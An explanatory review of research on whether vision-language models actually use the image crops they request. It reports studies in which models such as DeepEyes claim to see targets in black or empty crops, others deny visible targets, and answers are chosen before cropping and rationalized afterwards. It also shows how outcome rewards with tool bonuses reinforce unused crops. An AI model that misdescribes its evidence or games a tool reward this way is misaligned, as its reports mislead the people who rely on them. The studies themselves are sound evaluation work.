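A crop that misses the object does not prove that the model guessed, because the model still has the whole image in its input. In Hou and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 75.0% on V* without any tools, so the trained models could probably have answered most of these questions from the whole picture, although Hou and colleagues suggest that models often guess from cues in the text, such as the answer options. Because the model has the whole image, a crop that does show the cart doesn't prove that the model got "green" from it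 either. Researchers have to change the crop to find out whether it did.

### Does the answer change with the crop?

Liu and colleagues ran two intervention tests, one on the model's written reasoning and one on its crops. In their formulas, T is the text, V is the crops, and A is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. E is the average over all questions, and do( ) marks the part the researchers changed:

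Textual effect = E[A | do(T), V] − E[A | T, V]

Visual effect = E[A | do(V), T] − E[A | T, V]

Each effect is the accuracy after the change minus the accuracy before it, so an effect of −10 points means accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

GPT-4o changed the text by inserting a single mistake that pointed to one of the wrong answer options. It had to repeat the mistake throughout, so "the cart is green" might become "the cart is black" each time. A program changed a crop by randomly moving and resizing the box and returning that part of the image instead. The overlap between the old and new boxes had to be less than a tenth of the total area they covered.

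| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Textual effect (points) | Visual effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* | 89.00% | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | 76.25% | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | 70.75% | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* | 87.43% | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | 76.06% | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | 73.72% | −3.16 | −0.55 |

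All six textual effects were statistically significant, and none of the visual effects were. DeepEyes's drop of 1.05 points on V* amounts to two questions. Replacing the crops with random noise had average effects that were just as small, at most 0.7 points in either direction.

These results are good evidence that the two models' accuracy on these benchmarks hardly depended on what their crops showed. They are weaker evidence that text matters more than images, because the two changes are not equally strong. The inserted mistake points to a particular wrong answer, whereas a misplaced crop usually shows something irrelevant and doesn't support a different answer. The visual test also keeps the text fixed, and that text may already contain the answer. If the model wrote "the cart is green" before it cropped, those words remain in its context after the crop changes. Liu and colleagues call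 the analysis a diagnostic probe and do not claim strict causal identification.

A net change in accuracy can also understate how many answers changed. If a new crop turned 4% of answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, the visual effect would be zero although 8% of the answers had changed. Hou and colleagues counted changed answers directly on V*. They let the model continue after masking every crop, replacing it with noise, replacing it with a random region, or removing it. The table shows the range across these four alterations.

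| Model | Reasoning changed | Next tool call changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 2.6–6.3% | 0.0–0.5% | 4.7–5.8% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 16.8–39.7% | 2.6–18.3% | 1.0–4.2% |
| CodeV | 79.2–90.1% | 24.1–50.8% | 8.0–9.6% |

When its crop was useless, CodeV nearly always wrote something different and often made a different tool call, but it still gave the same final answer more than 90% of the time. Hou and colleagues found that it often switched to reasoning in text alone or answered directly. DeepEyes's behavior mostly didn't change. An unchanged answer can therefore come from a model that ignored its crop or from one that sensibly reacted to a bad crop by finding the answer another way. Checking only final answers doesn't distinguish these cases.

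### Questions that require zooming

If a model can answer from the whole image, changing the crop reveals little about whether it could use a crop when it needed one. For *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) therefore wrote 300 questions that should be impossible to answer at a glance. They searched crowded images of streets, shelves, documents and maps for tiny details, such as a book title or the lettering on a distant sign. In 297 of the questions, the detail takes up no more than 1% of the image.

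The researchers tested nine models, none of which scored above 18% without tools. In the main intervention test, a program replaced every crop with a black image of the same size. The model could still choose where to crop and how often. The researchers also tried other replacements with GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| What the model received | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6.33% | 7.67% |
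| Whole image, no tools | 14.33% | 16.33% |
| Whole image and real crops | 31.22% | 56.00% |
| Whole image and black crops | 8.33% | 12.00% |
| Whole image and blurred crops | 11.33% | 14.00% |
| Whole image and pixelated crops | 12.67% | 17.33% |
| Whole image and random crops | 23.67% | 25.67% |
| Whole image and random crops without the target | 10.33% | 13.33% |

Random crops helped both models, but some of those crops contained the target. When the team excluded the target, accuracy fell below the level without tools. Blurring or pixelating the crops, which keeps the rough layout of a scene but loses its fine detail, also removed nearly all of the benefit. On these questions, most of the accuracy that both models gained from the tool came from the details in their crops.

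The black crops somewhat exaggerate this reliance. GPT-5.4 lost 22.9 points when its crops were blacked out, but real crops had raised its score only 16.9 points above its score without tools. The 6-point difference suggests that the black images were themselves harmful. The evidence is clearer on HR-Bench, where three of the nine models scored lower with the whole image and black crops than with no image at all. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 38.5% with black crops and 47.5% from the question alone. Missing evidence can't explain that drop, since the model still had the whole image. The black images may have confused the models or kept them from giving a usable answer. The comparison with no tools is therefore a better measure of how much the crops contributed.

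GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from early 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models, so these scores do not show how well current models search images. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already not far behind the human score of 63.0%, which was based on a majority vote among three annotators.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from the questions. Chen and colleagues ran the same black-crop test on V*, and GPT-5.4 still scored 75.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%. A model can therefore do well on V* while making little use of its crops.

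The models also differ. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 97.4% on V* with real crops. With black crops, GPT-5.4 scored 21.5 points lower and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.1 points lower. All nine models lost at least 5 points on V*, while DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner lost less than 2 in the test by Liu and colleagues.

Harder questions don't make a model use its crops, either. On VisualNeedle, where zooming should help, DeepEyes scored 9.0% without tools and 7.7% with them.

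The procedures also differ. Liu and colleagues kept the text fixed, while Chen and colleagues let each run continue from the changed crop. This difference probably isn't the main explanation for the DeepEyes result, since Hou and colleagues also let the model continue and few of its answers changed.

### When the target is in the crop but the answer is wrong

VisualNeedle also shows that a model can make a crop containing the target and still answer incorrectly. GPT-5.4 made at least one crop covering the whole target in 77.0% of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 77.8%. Yet GPT-5.4 answered only 31.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.0% for Gemini.

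These figures imply that GPT-5.4 answered wrongly in at least 59% of the runs in which it had captured the target in a crop. It captured the target in 77.0% of runs and answered correctly in 31.2%. Even if every correct answer came from a run with such a crop, 45.8% of all runs (77.0% − 31.2%) had the target in a crop and still ended in a wrong answer, which is 59% of the 77.0%. The same calculation gives at least 28% for Gemini.

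Some of those crops may have been too large for the detail to be legible. When GPT-5.4 captured the target, it did so after 2.2 crops on average, then kept searching and made almost ten more. The counts don't show whether it misread the right crop, overlooked the target, or identified it and later rejected it.

A model's explanation does not reliably show whether it used a crop. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight open models by removing one object from an image, with no crop tool involved. The explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal strongly shifted the model's answer probabilities, and sometimes mentioned one whose removal shifted them only slightly. Sending images through the same editing program without removing anything caused smaller shifts, so editing flaws alone do not explain the result.

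### Does the model describe the crop truthfully?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models truthfully report what a crop shows in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (November 2026). They let each model request its first crop on a V* question, then replaced that crop with one centered on the target, one from a random region without the target, or a plain black or gray image. A judge model then read the next piece of reasoning and decided whether the tested model said that the target was visible.

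| Model | Denied seeing a target that was there | Claimed to see a target in a random crop without it | Claimed to see a target in a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes reported the target as present almost every time, whether or not it was there, so its low rate of denials is not evidence that it read the crops carefully. CodeV made the opposite error, usually reporting the target as absent when it was clearly visible. Pixel-Reasoner was more likely to report a target in a completely black image than in an ordinary crop that lacked it.

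These rates determine how much a reader can learn from each statement. If half of the crops contain the target, the chance that a claim to see it is correct is:

- **DeepEyes:** 98.4 / (98.4 + 98.8), or about 50%
- **Pixel-Reasoner:** 97.7 / (97.7 + 56.9), or about 63%
- **CodeV:** 12.1 / (12.1 + 0.7), or about 95%

DeepEyes's claims that the target is present give the reader no new information. CodeV's are rare but informative. Its frequent claims that the target is missing are uninformative, because each has only about a 53% chance of being true (99.3 / (99.3 + 87.9)).

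Four people labeled a sample of the responses without knowing which model had produced them, and the judge model agreed with their labels 95.6% of the time on the substituted images. The pattern also held when the models received their own crops. DeepEyes reported the target as visible in 94.1% of its crops that missed it, and CodeV reported it as not visible in 84.1% of its crops that showed it.

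Small models can avoid this failure. Zhao and colleagues trained their own model, FaithTwI, from the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions where zooming helps. It denied seeing 8.7% of the targets that were there and claimed to see 2.2% of those missing from a random crop.

The audit covers only the first response after a crop, so a model that makes a false statement there can still answer correctly. In one case, all three models correctly named Mickey Mouse. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner first claimed to see the character in crops that did not show it. CodeV cropped the right area, denied that the character was there, zoomed again and then answered correctly. An accurate description of a crop also doesn't show that the model used it, because the model can still take its answer from the whole image.

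### Two ways to decide what a crop contains

CodeV did best when Hou and colleagues checked whether crops contained a relevant object, yet it made by far the most false denials. Its training rewarded crops that contain something relevant to the question, but not accurate statements about them. The two audits also measured the content of crops differently:

| | Hou and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
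|---|---|---|
| Crops examined | All crops in a response | First crop only |
| What has to be visible | Any object the question mentions | The annotated target |
| Who or what decides | GPT-4o | Overlap with a marked box |
| Partly visible objects | Left to GPT-4o | Left out of the results |
| Answers included | Correct answers, for the 57% and 43% | Correct and incorrect answers |

The second method, which applies to the models' own crops, counts a crop as showing the target if it covers at least 90% of the marked box and as missing the target if it covers less than 10%. If a question asks for the color of a glove worn by a woman with an umbrella, a crop of the umbrella would pass under the first method but miss the target under the second.

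When the human annotators checked samples of each model's first crops, they found the target in 67.5% of CodeV's, 66.3% of DeepEyes's and 52.4% of Pixel-Reasoner's. By this measure, CodeV's clear lead over DeepEyes in the earlier audit almost disappears. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the samples were small and later crops did not count, but it suggests that the lead depends partly on how researchers define a relevant crop.

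Crops that show only part of the target are hard to judge. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, people disagreed with one another only about the models' own crops, and the judge model was much less reliable at deciding what those crops showed. The team therefore based its main results on substituted crops, where it knew in advance whether the target was present.

### Answers that come before the crop

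DeepEyes may describe its crops so badly because it has usually chosen an answer before it requests them. When asked about the color of a cart, for example, it described the cart's green body and handles, chose option D, and only then called the zoom tool. Zhao and colleagues found that it stated or clearly implied an answer before its first crop on 88.0% of V* questions. Its final answer matched that early answer 95.2% of the time, so on about 84% of all V* questions it gave an answer before seeing any crop and ended with the same one.

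A model that answers early could still use the crop to check its first impression, so an early answer alone does not prove post-rationalization. But DeepEyes's output describes the target as visible in nearly every crop, including black ones, so its crops rarely serve as a check.

Training seems to have strengthened this habit. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's reinforcement learning, false denials fell from 24.6% to zero, but false claims rose from 51.7% to 100%. Early answers cannot explain most of the other two models' false statements, because Pixel-Reasoner answered early on only 21.8% of questions and CodeV on 8.2%.

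## If the crops are often ignored, why does tool training raise accuracy?

Tool training raises accuracy mostly because the model gets better at answering from the whole image, and because the tool stops interfering with its answers. An outcome reward reinforces correct answers whether or not a crop helped, so every training attempt is practice at answering detailed questions about images. For example, when Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's V* score without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%.

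### Four ways a tool changes the score

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues separate these effects with a method called MED (Measure–Explain–Diagnose), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals during training, and test each checkpoint twice on the same questions. In one test, the model gets only the image and the question. In the other, the prompt also describes a crop tool, and the model may call it. The gap between the two accuracies is

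G = A<sub>with</sub> − A<sub>without</sub>

The gap has four parts, each a share of all questions:

G = recovered after a call + recovered without a call − lost after a call − lost without a call

A recovered question is one the model gets wrong without the tool and right when the tool is available. A lost question is the reverse. An answer can change even if the model doesn't call the tool, because the tool's description in the prompt can affect what the model writes.

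Take an invented test of 100 questions, of which the model answers 60 correctly without the tool. With the tool available, some answers change:

| | After a call | Without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 9 | 1 |
| Lost | 5 | 1 |

The model now answers 60 + 9 + 1 − 5 − 1 = 64 questions correctly, so the gap is 4 points, although 16 answers changed.

Now suppose that after more training the model answers 70 questions correctly without the tool. With the tool, it corrects 6 wrong answers and loses 2 right ones, so it scores 74. Its score with the tool has risen from 64 to 74, but its score without the tool has risen by the same 10 points, so the gap between them is still 4 points. Someone who tested only with the tool might credit the rise to better cropping.

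Each part is also a product of three rates. If the model would fail 40 of 100 questions without the tool, calls the tool on 30 of those 40, and gets 9 of those 30 right, then the first part is 40% × 75% × 30% = 9%. The three rates show whether a part changed because the model had fewer failures left to fix, because it called the tool more or less often, or because its calls worked better.

### What improved during training

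Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been trained with a crop tool before, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. Both models trained on about 15,000 questions and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the models' average accuracy on six benchmarks that test perception of fine visual detail, including V* and HR-Bench.

| Model | Stage | Without tool | With tool | Gap (points) |
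|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before training | 48.36% | 41.93% | −6.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After training | 63.36% | 65.35% | +1.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before training | 52.99% | 61.24% | +8.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | After training | 69.31% | 74.23% | +4.92 |

Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 23.4 points with the tool and 15.0 points without it. Most of the 8.4-point difference came from undoing the tool's initial harm, since using it had lowered the model's accuracy by 6.4 points before training. Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool than with it, so the crops' contribution to its accuracy fell during training.

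Ma and colleagues also add up the changes over all of training and find that changes in the gap make up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets these figures as the share of the improvement due to tool use. That overstates the tool's contribution, because the measure counts a shrinking gap as well as a growing one, and Qwen3-VL's gap shrank.

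The clearest effect of training was to make tool calls less harmful. Among questions that Qwen2.5-VL could answer without the tool, calling it led to a wrong answer 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, the rate fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. Training did not clearly make calls better at fixing failures. On questions the model got wrong without the tool, the success rate with it went from 9.7% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 41.1% to 36.6% for Qwen3-VL, and both changes are within the margin of error.

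The second comparison slightly understates the tool's benefit, because the questions a model still fails late in training are the hardest ones. On the fixed set of questions each model had failed at the start, success after a tool call rose substantially, but the model had also learned to answer some of those questions without the tool.

The researchers examined questions from three of the benchmarks, choosing ones that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training. The trained model also failed 370 of these questions with the tool available. It made no tool call in 271 of those failures. The researchers sampled 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. In the 99 failures where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong region 52 times. In another 37, it cropped the right region and still answered wrongly, although a person could read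 the answer in the crop. In the last 10, the crop was in the right place but the target was still too hard to make out.

Practice at answering questions, without any crops, was enough to produce the improvement in accuracy. Ma and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with no tool. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after tool training, while Qwen3-VL reached 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. The part of each model that encodes the image stayed frozen throughout, so the models must have learned to make better use of visual information they already had.

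The same control gives a fairer estimate of how much the tool helps. Qwen2.5-VL scored only about 1 point higher with tool training and a tool than with neither. The difference was about 6 points for Qwen3-VL, which had already learned to use crops, so the crops did help that model.

These results come from one tool, two fairly small models and a reward for correct answers alone. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that included a call made Qwen2.5-VL call more often, and it both recovered and lost more questions as a result. Other training methods can do better. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* applies the same four-part accounting to a method that depends on the choice of training data. On OCRBench, the tool's net effect went from −2.8 to +4.4 points, and recoveries after calls also rose. On MathVision, a set of math problems, the net effect stayed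 near zero.

### The same questions, solved without tools

In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared which questions each system solved, because two systems can have equal scores but solve different questions. They ran Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that write code to edit images or calculate, first normally and then with instructions not to write code. They also trained a separate model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions from DeepEyesV2's training data, with every tool call removed.

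Of the questions DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by the agent without tools or by the separate model. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. The test allows two attempts without tools at each question, and some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses, so these figures somewhat understate what the tools contributed. Still, overall accuracy on V* was also similar with and without tools. DeepEyesV2 scored 82.2% with tools and 80.6% without, Thyme scored 82.7% with and 83.8% without, and the model that had never seen a tool call scored 83.2%.

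In one case, the agent was asked what material a glove was made of. It wrote and ran a program, then answered. The program had only reloaded and displayed the original image, so the evidence trail contained a successful tool call that added no information.

### Crop requests that return nothing

Requesting a crop may help even if the crop itself adds little. To make the request, a model has to write down what it is looking for and where, which could direct its attention even without a picture in return. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* with a method called TextCall. The model writes a normal crop request, but the system returns only a text notice that it skipped the image.

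TextCall uses the placeholder in both training and testing, so the missing image can't confuse the model as a black crop might. The team trained pairs of models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same examples, one model in each pair with real crops and the other with the placeholder. The last column is the average over V* and five other benchmarks.

| Version | Tool output | V* | Six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
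| Untrained, answering directly | None | 80.63% | 73.93% |
| Untrained, with the tool | Crops | 62.83% | 60.85% |
| 9,500 examples | Crops | 71.73% | 64.39% |
| 9,500 examples | Placeholder | 76.96% | 68.62% |
| 65,000 examples | Crops | 78.53% | 69.84% |
| 65,000 examples | Placeholder | 78.01% | 71.23% |
| 65,000 examples, then reinforcement learning | Placeholder | 81.68% | 69.31% |

With 9,500 examples, the placeholder version was 5.2 points better on V*. With 65,000, it was 0.5 points worse on V* (one question out of 191) but 1.4 points better on average. Each version was trained only once, so small differences may be chance, but there is no sign in this comparison that seeing the crops helped. Skipping them also cut the time per question by 29%.

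Shao and colleagues then trained both 65,000-example versions further with reinforcement learning. The version that received real crops stopped requesting them by step 300 and was still answering directly at step 800. The placeholder version also stopped temporarily around step 200, but at step 800 it called the tool on about 75% of questions. Its V* score rose to 81.68%, while its average over the six benchmarks fell by about 2 points.

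The researchers treat this as a sign that TextCall keeps tool use stable. But the version that could see its crops stopped calling the tool, and the version that kept calling it got nothing back, so the number of calls is weak evidence of whether a model uses the results.

### Does the request text carry the benefit?

Shao and colleagues propose that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes before the tool returns an image. This request text includes the model's reasoning, its description of the target and the coordinates. To support this, they had Gemini 3 Flash answer 1,000 training questions from different inputs. It scored 51.2% from the question alone, 73.5% with the original image, 73.1% with the request text instead of the image, and 79.4% with both.

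So the text contains useful information. But the model that wrote it had seen the image and may have put its answer into its reasoning, as DeepEyes usually does. The team checked the code in the requests and found the answer in fewer than 1% of cases, but reports no such check of the reasoning. The comparison was also with the whole original image, not the crop, so it doesn't show that the request text can replace a crop.

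The team also trained versions on 9,500 examples with parts of the request text removed. On V*, the scores were:

| Text left in the training examples | V* |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and crop code | 76.96% |
| Reasoning only | 67.02% |
| Crop code only | 64.92% |
| Neither | 79.06% |

The first three rows fit the hypothesis, since removing either part lowers the score. The last row does not, because the model trained with no request text did best. Shao and colleagues explain that this model had nothing to learn about tools and answered directly instead. That is plausible, but if so, direct answering beat the full request text on V*. The text did help on CV-Bench-2D, one of the other two benchmarks in this test. The model trained with the full text scored 70.93% there, and the model trained with neither part scored 63.21%.

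In another experiment, the researchers trained one version of Qwen3-VL-8B on examples with correct coordinates and another on examples with coordinates shuffled between images. The first averaged 78.3% on four benchmarks and the second 78.6%. If the text worked by telling the model where to look, the shuffled coordinates should have lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that having to name a region may help even if the region is wrong, which is a weaker claim than the original one.

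Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, came closer to testing the request itself. They stopped a model trained with an outcome reward at its first crop request on each V* question and made it answer. Compared with answering just before the request, its accuracy was 2.8 points lower when it answered after the request and a random patch of the image, and 1.1 points lower when it answered after the request and the real crop. Neither the request nor the crop helped, though differences this small amount to a few questions, and a random patch may be distracting. The model also kept its earlier reasoning throughout, so the test can't rule out a benefit from that reasoning.

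The result depends on the reward used in training. After training with a different reward, given only for crops that improve the answer, the model scored 6.8 points higher with the real crop than when it answered immediately, and 11.0 points higher than with a random patch.

Guo and colleagues took finished runs from their two agents, blanked out either the tool call or its result, and had the agent answer again. On photographs, DeepEyesV2's answers stayed right or stayed wrong on 90.0% of questions when it kept only the call, and on 82.8% when it kept only the result. The second figure is no higher than with no tools at all. For Thyme, both figures were above 99%. DeepEyesV2's answers therefore seem to depend on the text of its tool call, but that text doesn't necessarily help, since it could equally lead the agent to repeat a wrong answer.

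### A benchmark that rarely needs crops

A simpler explanation for the TextCall results is that imitation training brought no gain on V* over direct answering, so there was no gain for either the crops or the request text to explain. The untrained model, answering directly, scored 80.63% on V*, higher than either version trained on 65,000 examples. It also had the highest average in the table. Training did raise the V* score from 62.83% to about 78%, but only relative to the untrained model using an unfamiliar tool.

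The 80.63% is higher than the scores several other teams measured for the same model on V*, which ranged from 77.0% to 78.5%. Against the lowest of these, both trained versions would show a small gain. But Shao and colleagues' figure is the best one to compare with their own models, and a lead of four or five questions is too small to show that training did harm. V* seems a poor test of whether crops help, because a 7-billion-parameter model can answer about four in five of its questions without any.

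Larger models can answer even more questions directly. *ZoomLynx* (2026) reports direct V* scores of 87.43% for GPT-5.5, 89.01% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.15% for Qwen3.8-max. Similarly, the nine models in Chen and colleagues' black-crop test scored between 76% and 87% on V* when every crop came back black. They scored between 92% and 97% with real crops, so crops still help with the few remaining questions, and strong models do use them there.

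### How much a relevant crop reveals

When Gemini 3.1 Pro answers a V* question correctly and shows a crop of the right object, it may not have needed the crop. It scores 97.38% with crops and 89.01% without. Even if it would get every question it misses with crops right without them, it must answer at least 86.39% of the questions correctly both ways (89.01 − 2.62). So it could have given at least about 89% of its correct answers without crops (86.39 / 97.38). This is an approximation because the two scores come from different studies. On VisualNeedle, where the details are too small to see at a glance, the same model scores 56.00% with crops and 16.33% without, so at most about 29% of its correct answers could have come from the whole image (16.33 / 56.00).

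The same crop is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer in the first case and much stronger evidence in the second. The difference comes from the question and doesn't appear in the evidence trail. A reader can get some idea of which case applies by running the model several times without the tool. If it keeps giving the same answer, the crop is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

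If the model fails without the tool and succeeds with it, the crop probably mattered. Ma and colleagues collected 269 questions that their trained models got right only after calling the tool, and had two people and Gemini 3 Pro judge whether the crop had helped. All three agreed that it had helped in 93% of Qwen3-VL's cases, but in only 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's. In the other cases, the answer may have changed for reasons unrelated to what the crop showed.

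Running the model without the tool shows only whether it needed the crop, not whether it used the crop when the tool was available. Removing a passage from a text has the same limitation.

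## Can training make models rely on the evidence they show?

Training can make small models rely somewhat more on their crops, but rewarding better crops doesn't necessarily teach a model to read them. In the best result so far, a model from November 2026 correctly reported whether a crop contained its target 94.5% of the time. Most of that accuracy came from training on 1,000 worked examples, not from the reward.

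### Why training produces unused crops

DeepEyes learned to zoom from an outcome reward with a bonus for using the tool. *Learning Where to Look* gives a version of this reward with its own weights:

R = 0.8 · r<sub>acc</sub> + 1.2 · r<sub>tool</sub> + 0.2 · r<sub>fmt</sub>

Here r<sub>acc</sub> is 1 for a correct answer, r<sub>tool</sub> is 1 if the answer is correct and the model used the zoom tool, and r<sub>fmt</sub> is −1 if the model broke the required format. Nothing in the formula depends on what the crop shows. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question about the color of a cart:

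| Attempt | Reward | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| Crops the cart, answers correctly | 2.0 | +0.94 |
| Crops the sky, answers correctly | 2.0 | +0.94 |
| Makes no crop, answers correctly | 0.8 | −0.47 |
| Crops the cart, answers wrongly | 0.0 | −1.41 |

Training reinforces the crop of the sky as strongly as the first crop of the cart, and ARM-Thinker's bonus has the same problem. Training also discourages the good crop in the last attempt.

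The reward still indirectly favors reading the crops, as ARM-Thinker's does, but this incentive shrinks as the model gets better at answering from the whole image. If the model is right 60% of the time without reading the crop and 90% of the time with it, reading raises the expected reward from 1.2 to 1.8. Once the model is right 88% of the time without the crop, reading the same crop raises the expected reward only from 1.76 to 1.80.

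Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern by repeating DeepEyes's training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 80 steps using DeepEyes's released code and 47,000 questions, and tested a checkpoint every ten steps.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| V* accuracy without tools | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| HR-Bench 4K accuracy without tools | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Denied seeing a target that was in the crop | 24.6% | 0% |
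| Claimed to see a target that was not in the crop | 51.7% | 100% |

By the end, having the tool added 2.2 points to the model's accuracy on V* and cost it 2.0 points on HR-Bench 4K.

The two trends fit the explanation, but seeing them together in a single run can't prove it. At the start, the model already made false claims about half of the crops without a target, so the reward strengthened an existing habit. Something similar may happen with text, since search agents trained mainly on an outcome reward cited their sources no better than the model they started from.

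### Rewarding relevant crops

One remedy is to score the crops themselves. Hou and colleagues trained CodeV this way, with a method called TAPO (tool-aware policy optimization):

R = λ<sub>acc</sub> · r<sub>acc</sub> + λ<sub>tool</sub> · r<sub>tool</sub>

The second term, r<sub>tool</sub>, is the average score of the model's tool calls. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the question and a tool output and assesses whether the output contains any useful evidence. A crop that shows one of two relevant objects passes. Very large or cluttered crops should fail, and obvious misuse of the tool gets a negative score. The weight λ<sub>tool</sub> is smaller than λ<sub>acc</sub>, so a correct answer still counts most.

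The judge doesn't see the model's code or reasoning. In early experiments, Hou and colleagues found that judging these directly was unreliable and expensive. A crop is easier to check, and the model's reasoning can't persuade the judge to accept a bad one.

From the same starting point, training with TAPO reached an average of 69.7% on perception benchmarks. Training that rewarded only accuracy reached 67.5% and eventually led the model to stop using tools. CodeV's crops also showed relevant objects more often than those of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, and altering the crops changed somewhat more of CodeV's answers than of theirs.

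Yet in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, CodeV's responses denied the presence of 87.9% of the targets. TAPO can't discourage these denials because its judge isn't given the model's text about a crop. Suppose CodeV makes a good crop of the cart, writes that the cart isn't there, and then makes another good crop. Its tool score is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, the same as if it had identified the cart in the first crop.

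The formula explains why false denials weren't penalized, but not why they were so common. Before reinforcement learning, CodeV was trained on supervised examples that included answers refined over several rounds. These may have taught it to zoom again regardless of what the first crop showed. Whatever the cause, rewarding a model for finding the right evidence can fail to train it to read that evidence truthfully.

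### Rewarding crops that are enough to answer from

Liu and colleagues, who had found that misplaced crops barely affected DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, set a stricter standard. Under their method, SCCM (sufficient-component cause model learning), the crops must be enough to answer the question and as small as possible:

R = r<sub>acc</sub> + r<sub>fmt</sub> + α · r<sub>s</sub> · r<sub>m</sub>

The sufficiency score r<sub>s</sub> is 1 if a judge model gives the correct answer from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The minimality score r<sub>m</sub> compares the amount of image data in the crops with the average for other attempts at the question:

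r<sub>m</sub> = average image tokens in the group / image tokens in this attempt

If the average is 1,000 tokens, an attempt with 500 scores 2 and an attempt with 2,000 scores 0.5. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a tiny crop that doesn't support the answer earns nothing extra.

The crops improved a great deal. GPT-4o could answer 75.9% of V* questions from the trained model's crops, compared with 41.0% from those of Pixel-Reasoner, whose training recipe SCCM builds on. With the trained model's crops, it could answer 89.6% of questions about a single object and 55.3% of questions about the relative positions of two objects.

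Reliance improved much less. Misplacing the crops lowered the trained model's V* accuracy by 3.66 points (seven of 191 questions) and Pixel-Reasoner's by 1.64. The average drops on HR-Bench 4K and 8K were 0.63 and 1.66 points, small enough to be due to chance. Planting a mistake in the trained model's written reasoning lowered its V* accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 8.2 for Pixel-Reasoner, so its answers also became more sensitive to its text.

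The visual test keeps the model's earlier text fixed, so it may miss some of the crops' influence. Still, the reward allows post-rationalization, because a model can choose "green" from the whole image, then crop the cart accurately and get the full reward.

### Comparing crops from the same point

TAPO and SCCM both add the score for the crops to one reward for the whole attempt, so the reward doesn't distinguish errors in choosing a crop from errors in interpreting one. *Learning Where to Look* found that, after DeepEyes-style training, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.05% of V* questions correctly, and about 79% of its remaining errors came mainly from choosing the wrong area to crop.

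Observation Policy Optimization, the method in that paper, gives the choice of crop its own training signal:

1. **Start.** The model makes two ordinary attempts at a question.
2. **Branch.** Software finds the crop requests where the model was least certain about the coordinates. It goes back to the text just before such a request and has the model continue again, up to six times in total. It discards crops that largely repeat earlier ones.
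3. **Judge.** A judge model receives the question, the correct answer and each crop, and labels the crop insufficient (−1), partial (0) or sufficient (1).
4. **Compare.** The method compares crops that branched from the same point. If there is one with each label, their weights are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

These weights apply only to the tokens that specify the crop, so a good crop gets credit even if the model then answers wrongly. This corrects the problem in the last row of the cart example.

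With the same training questions, the method scored higher overall than DeepEyes-style training on every benchmark:

| Starting model | Benchmark | DeepEyes-style training | Observation Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HR-Bench 8K | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | V* | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HR-Bench 8K | 77.8% | 80.8% |

Everything the model writes after a crop still depends on the outcome reward and the tool bonus. DeepEyes learned from that same combination to always claim it saw its target. The method could therefore produce a model that finds the right region and then misdescribes or ignores it, and accuracy figures can't rule this out.

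### Rewarding what the model does with a result

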